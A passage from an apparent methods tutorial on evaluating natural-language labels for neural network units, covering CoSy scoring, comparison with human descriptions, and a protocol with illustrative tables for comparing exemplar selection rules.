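Kopf and colleagues checked the method on classifier output units, whose correct labels are the class names. For a ResNet18, the correct names had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for randomly chosen names. Generated pictures of a class activated its unit slightly more than photographs did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

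CoSy would let a researcher with dataset B, which has no zebras, find out how the stripe unit responds to zebras. But somebody would have to propose the label "zebras" first. CoSy generates pictures only of what a label mentions, so it can't show how the unit responds to anything the label leaves out.

The stripe unit makes this easy to see. Suppose the generated pictures activate the unit as much as real ones do, and dataset A supplies the controls:

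| Label | AUROC | MAD |
|---|---:|---:|
| "zebras" | 0.997 | 7.4 |
| "striped fabric" | 0.982 | 4.4 |
| "fences and blinds" | 0.935 | 1.4 |

All three labels get a high AUROC, although each omits most of what the unit responds to. MAD separates them more clearly, but it gives the highest score to the label whose pictures activate the unit most. "Striped patterns" is a better label, but its pictures would probably include some fences, so it would score below "zebras" on both measures. Kopf and colleagues assume that a good label describes inputs that strongly activate the unit, and CoSy tests whether a label does this.

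CoSy tests whether images that fit the label activate the unit, while ratings of the strongest images test whether those images fit the label, so each method can miss errors that the other would reveal. The label "animals" would get good ratings but a poor CoSy score, because many of the generated animals would have no stripes. "Zebras" would do well on both, and only images from the middle of the unit's activation range would show that it is too narrow.

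The generator can also cause errors. It may add things that usually appear with the label's subject. If it often puts zebras in its pictures of savannas, "savanna" could score well for a unit that responds to zebras and ignores grass and trees. It may also draw specialised subjects so badly that a correct label fails. Because the controls are photographs, almost any label could score well for a unit that responds to the look of generated images. Using pictures generated from other units' labels as controls would guard against this.

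### Comparing labels with human descriptions

Some studies score a label by how closely it resembles a person's description of the same unit. These descriptions usually come from the set that Hernandez and colleagues collected to train MILAN. The people who wrote them saw only the 15 images that activated each unit most strongly. Kopf and colleagues object that this comparison measures how well a label matches those images, which may not represent the unit's overall behaviour.

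For the stripe unit, the human descriptions would all mention zebras. "Zebras" would therefore score higher than "parallel stripes", even though the people who wrote the descriptions had no more information than the describer.

Bai and colleagues gave every unit the same label, "depictions", and it scored higher than the labels from any of the methods they tested. They concluded that the human descriptions can't serve as ground truth for comparing methods.

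A likely reason is that a specific but wrong label gets a lower text-similarity score than a vague one. "Depictions" is slightly similar to almost any description of a picture, whereas "brown snakes" matches very few. Any study that scores labels by text similarity should include a constant label for comparison. Gu and colleagues found that CLIP scores, which compare text with images, can be just as uninformative.

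### A protocol for comparing two selection rules

Label scores depend on more than the selection rule. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that such scores mix the quality of the labelling and testing with how interpretable the units are in the first place. A researcher who wants to know which of two rules is better should therefore keep everything else the same:

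1. Choose the units at random, before seeing any labels, and use the same units for both rules.
2. Keep half of the probing dataset for testing, together with a second dataset from another source. Remove test images that nearly duplicate an image in the half used for exemplars.
3. Give one describer the same prompt and the same number of images under both rules.
4. Repeat the selection at least three times per unit. Top-k selection always returns the same images, so draw a new random sample of the exemplar half each time and apply both rules to it.
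5. For each unit, divide the active range into bands at fixed activation values, and draw the same number of test images from each band. Add random inactive images and some that closely resemble the active ones. Use the same test images for every label.
6. Ask people, or a model other than the describer, whether each image fits the label, without revealing its activation.
7. Score two controls in the same way: a constant label, and labels swapped between units.

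Fixed activation values are better than percentiles in step 5, because the top tenth of one dataset may activate the unit far more strongly than the top tenth of the other. If the second dataset has no images in a band, the researcher should report the band as untested rather than score it as zero.

The results for each label are the share of test images that fit it in each band, and the share of inactive images that fit it. For the stripe unit, they might look like this:

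| Label | Above 7 | 4 to 7 | 1 to 3 | Random inactive images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "zebras" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "zebras and horses" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| "parallel stripes" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Recall over the whole active range is the average of the bands' recall values, weighted by each band's number of images in the full dataset. For "zebras", this is 6% × 100% = 0.06, as before.

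Precision needs a similar correction, because a test with equal numbers of active and inactive images makes active images look too common. If a share $\pi$ of the dataset is active, the label has recall $r$, and it fits a share $f$ of the inactive images, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

A label such as "stripes or horses" would have a precision of 0.98 on a balanced test with randomly drawn inactive images, but 0.83 in dataset A, where only 10% of images are active. This calculation should exclude the closely matched inactive images because the researcher picked them for being difficult. Their results belong in a separate column.

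To compare the rules, the researcher subtracts one rule's score from the other's for each unit and averages the differences. With $U$ units and $R$ repeated selections, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_u^2}{U} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{UR}},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is how much the true difference varies between units, and $\sigma_s$ is how much one unit's difference varies between selections. Suppose these are 10 and 15 points. Then 200 units with three selections each give a standard error of 0.94 points, while 600 units with one selection each give 0.74 for the same number of labels. More units are the better investment for finding the average effect. The repeats are still worth having for at least some units, because they show how far a single label depends on the draw.

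A difference between rules is more convincing if it appears on both datasets than if it appears only on the first. If a rule performs better on the held-out half of the probing dataset but not on the second dataset, its labels probably describe something particular to the probing dataset.

### What to report with a label

A label is hard to interpret without a record of how the researcher made and tested it. The right-hand column gives an invented record for the stripe unit and its label, "parallel stripes, most strongly on zebras".

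| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, layer, unit and pooling | Channel 212 of the last convolutional layer, mean over positions |
| Probing dataset | Half of dataset A, 5,000 images, none added |
| Selection rule | 20 images, drawn equally from activations of 1–4, 4–7 and 7–10 |
| Contrast images | 6 horses on grass, activations near 0 |
| Describer | Model name and version, full prompt, activations printed under the images |
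| Images left out | 3 near-duplicates |
| Test images | 30 per band and 60 inactive, from each of two datasets |
| Judge | Three people per image |
| Fit | Every band 97% or higher, inactive images 2% |
| Repeated selections | Same meaning in 3 out of 3 |

A list of thousands of labels may not have room for all of this beside each entry. Most of the rows are the same for every unit, so the researcher can give them once. The range of activations over which a label holds is the most useful thing to keep next to it. "Zebras, above 7" correctly describes the stripe unit, but "zebras" alone would lead a reader to expect no response to a striped shirt.
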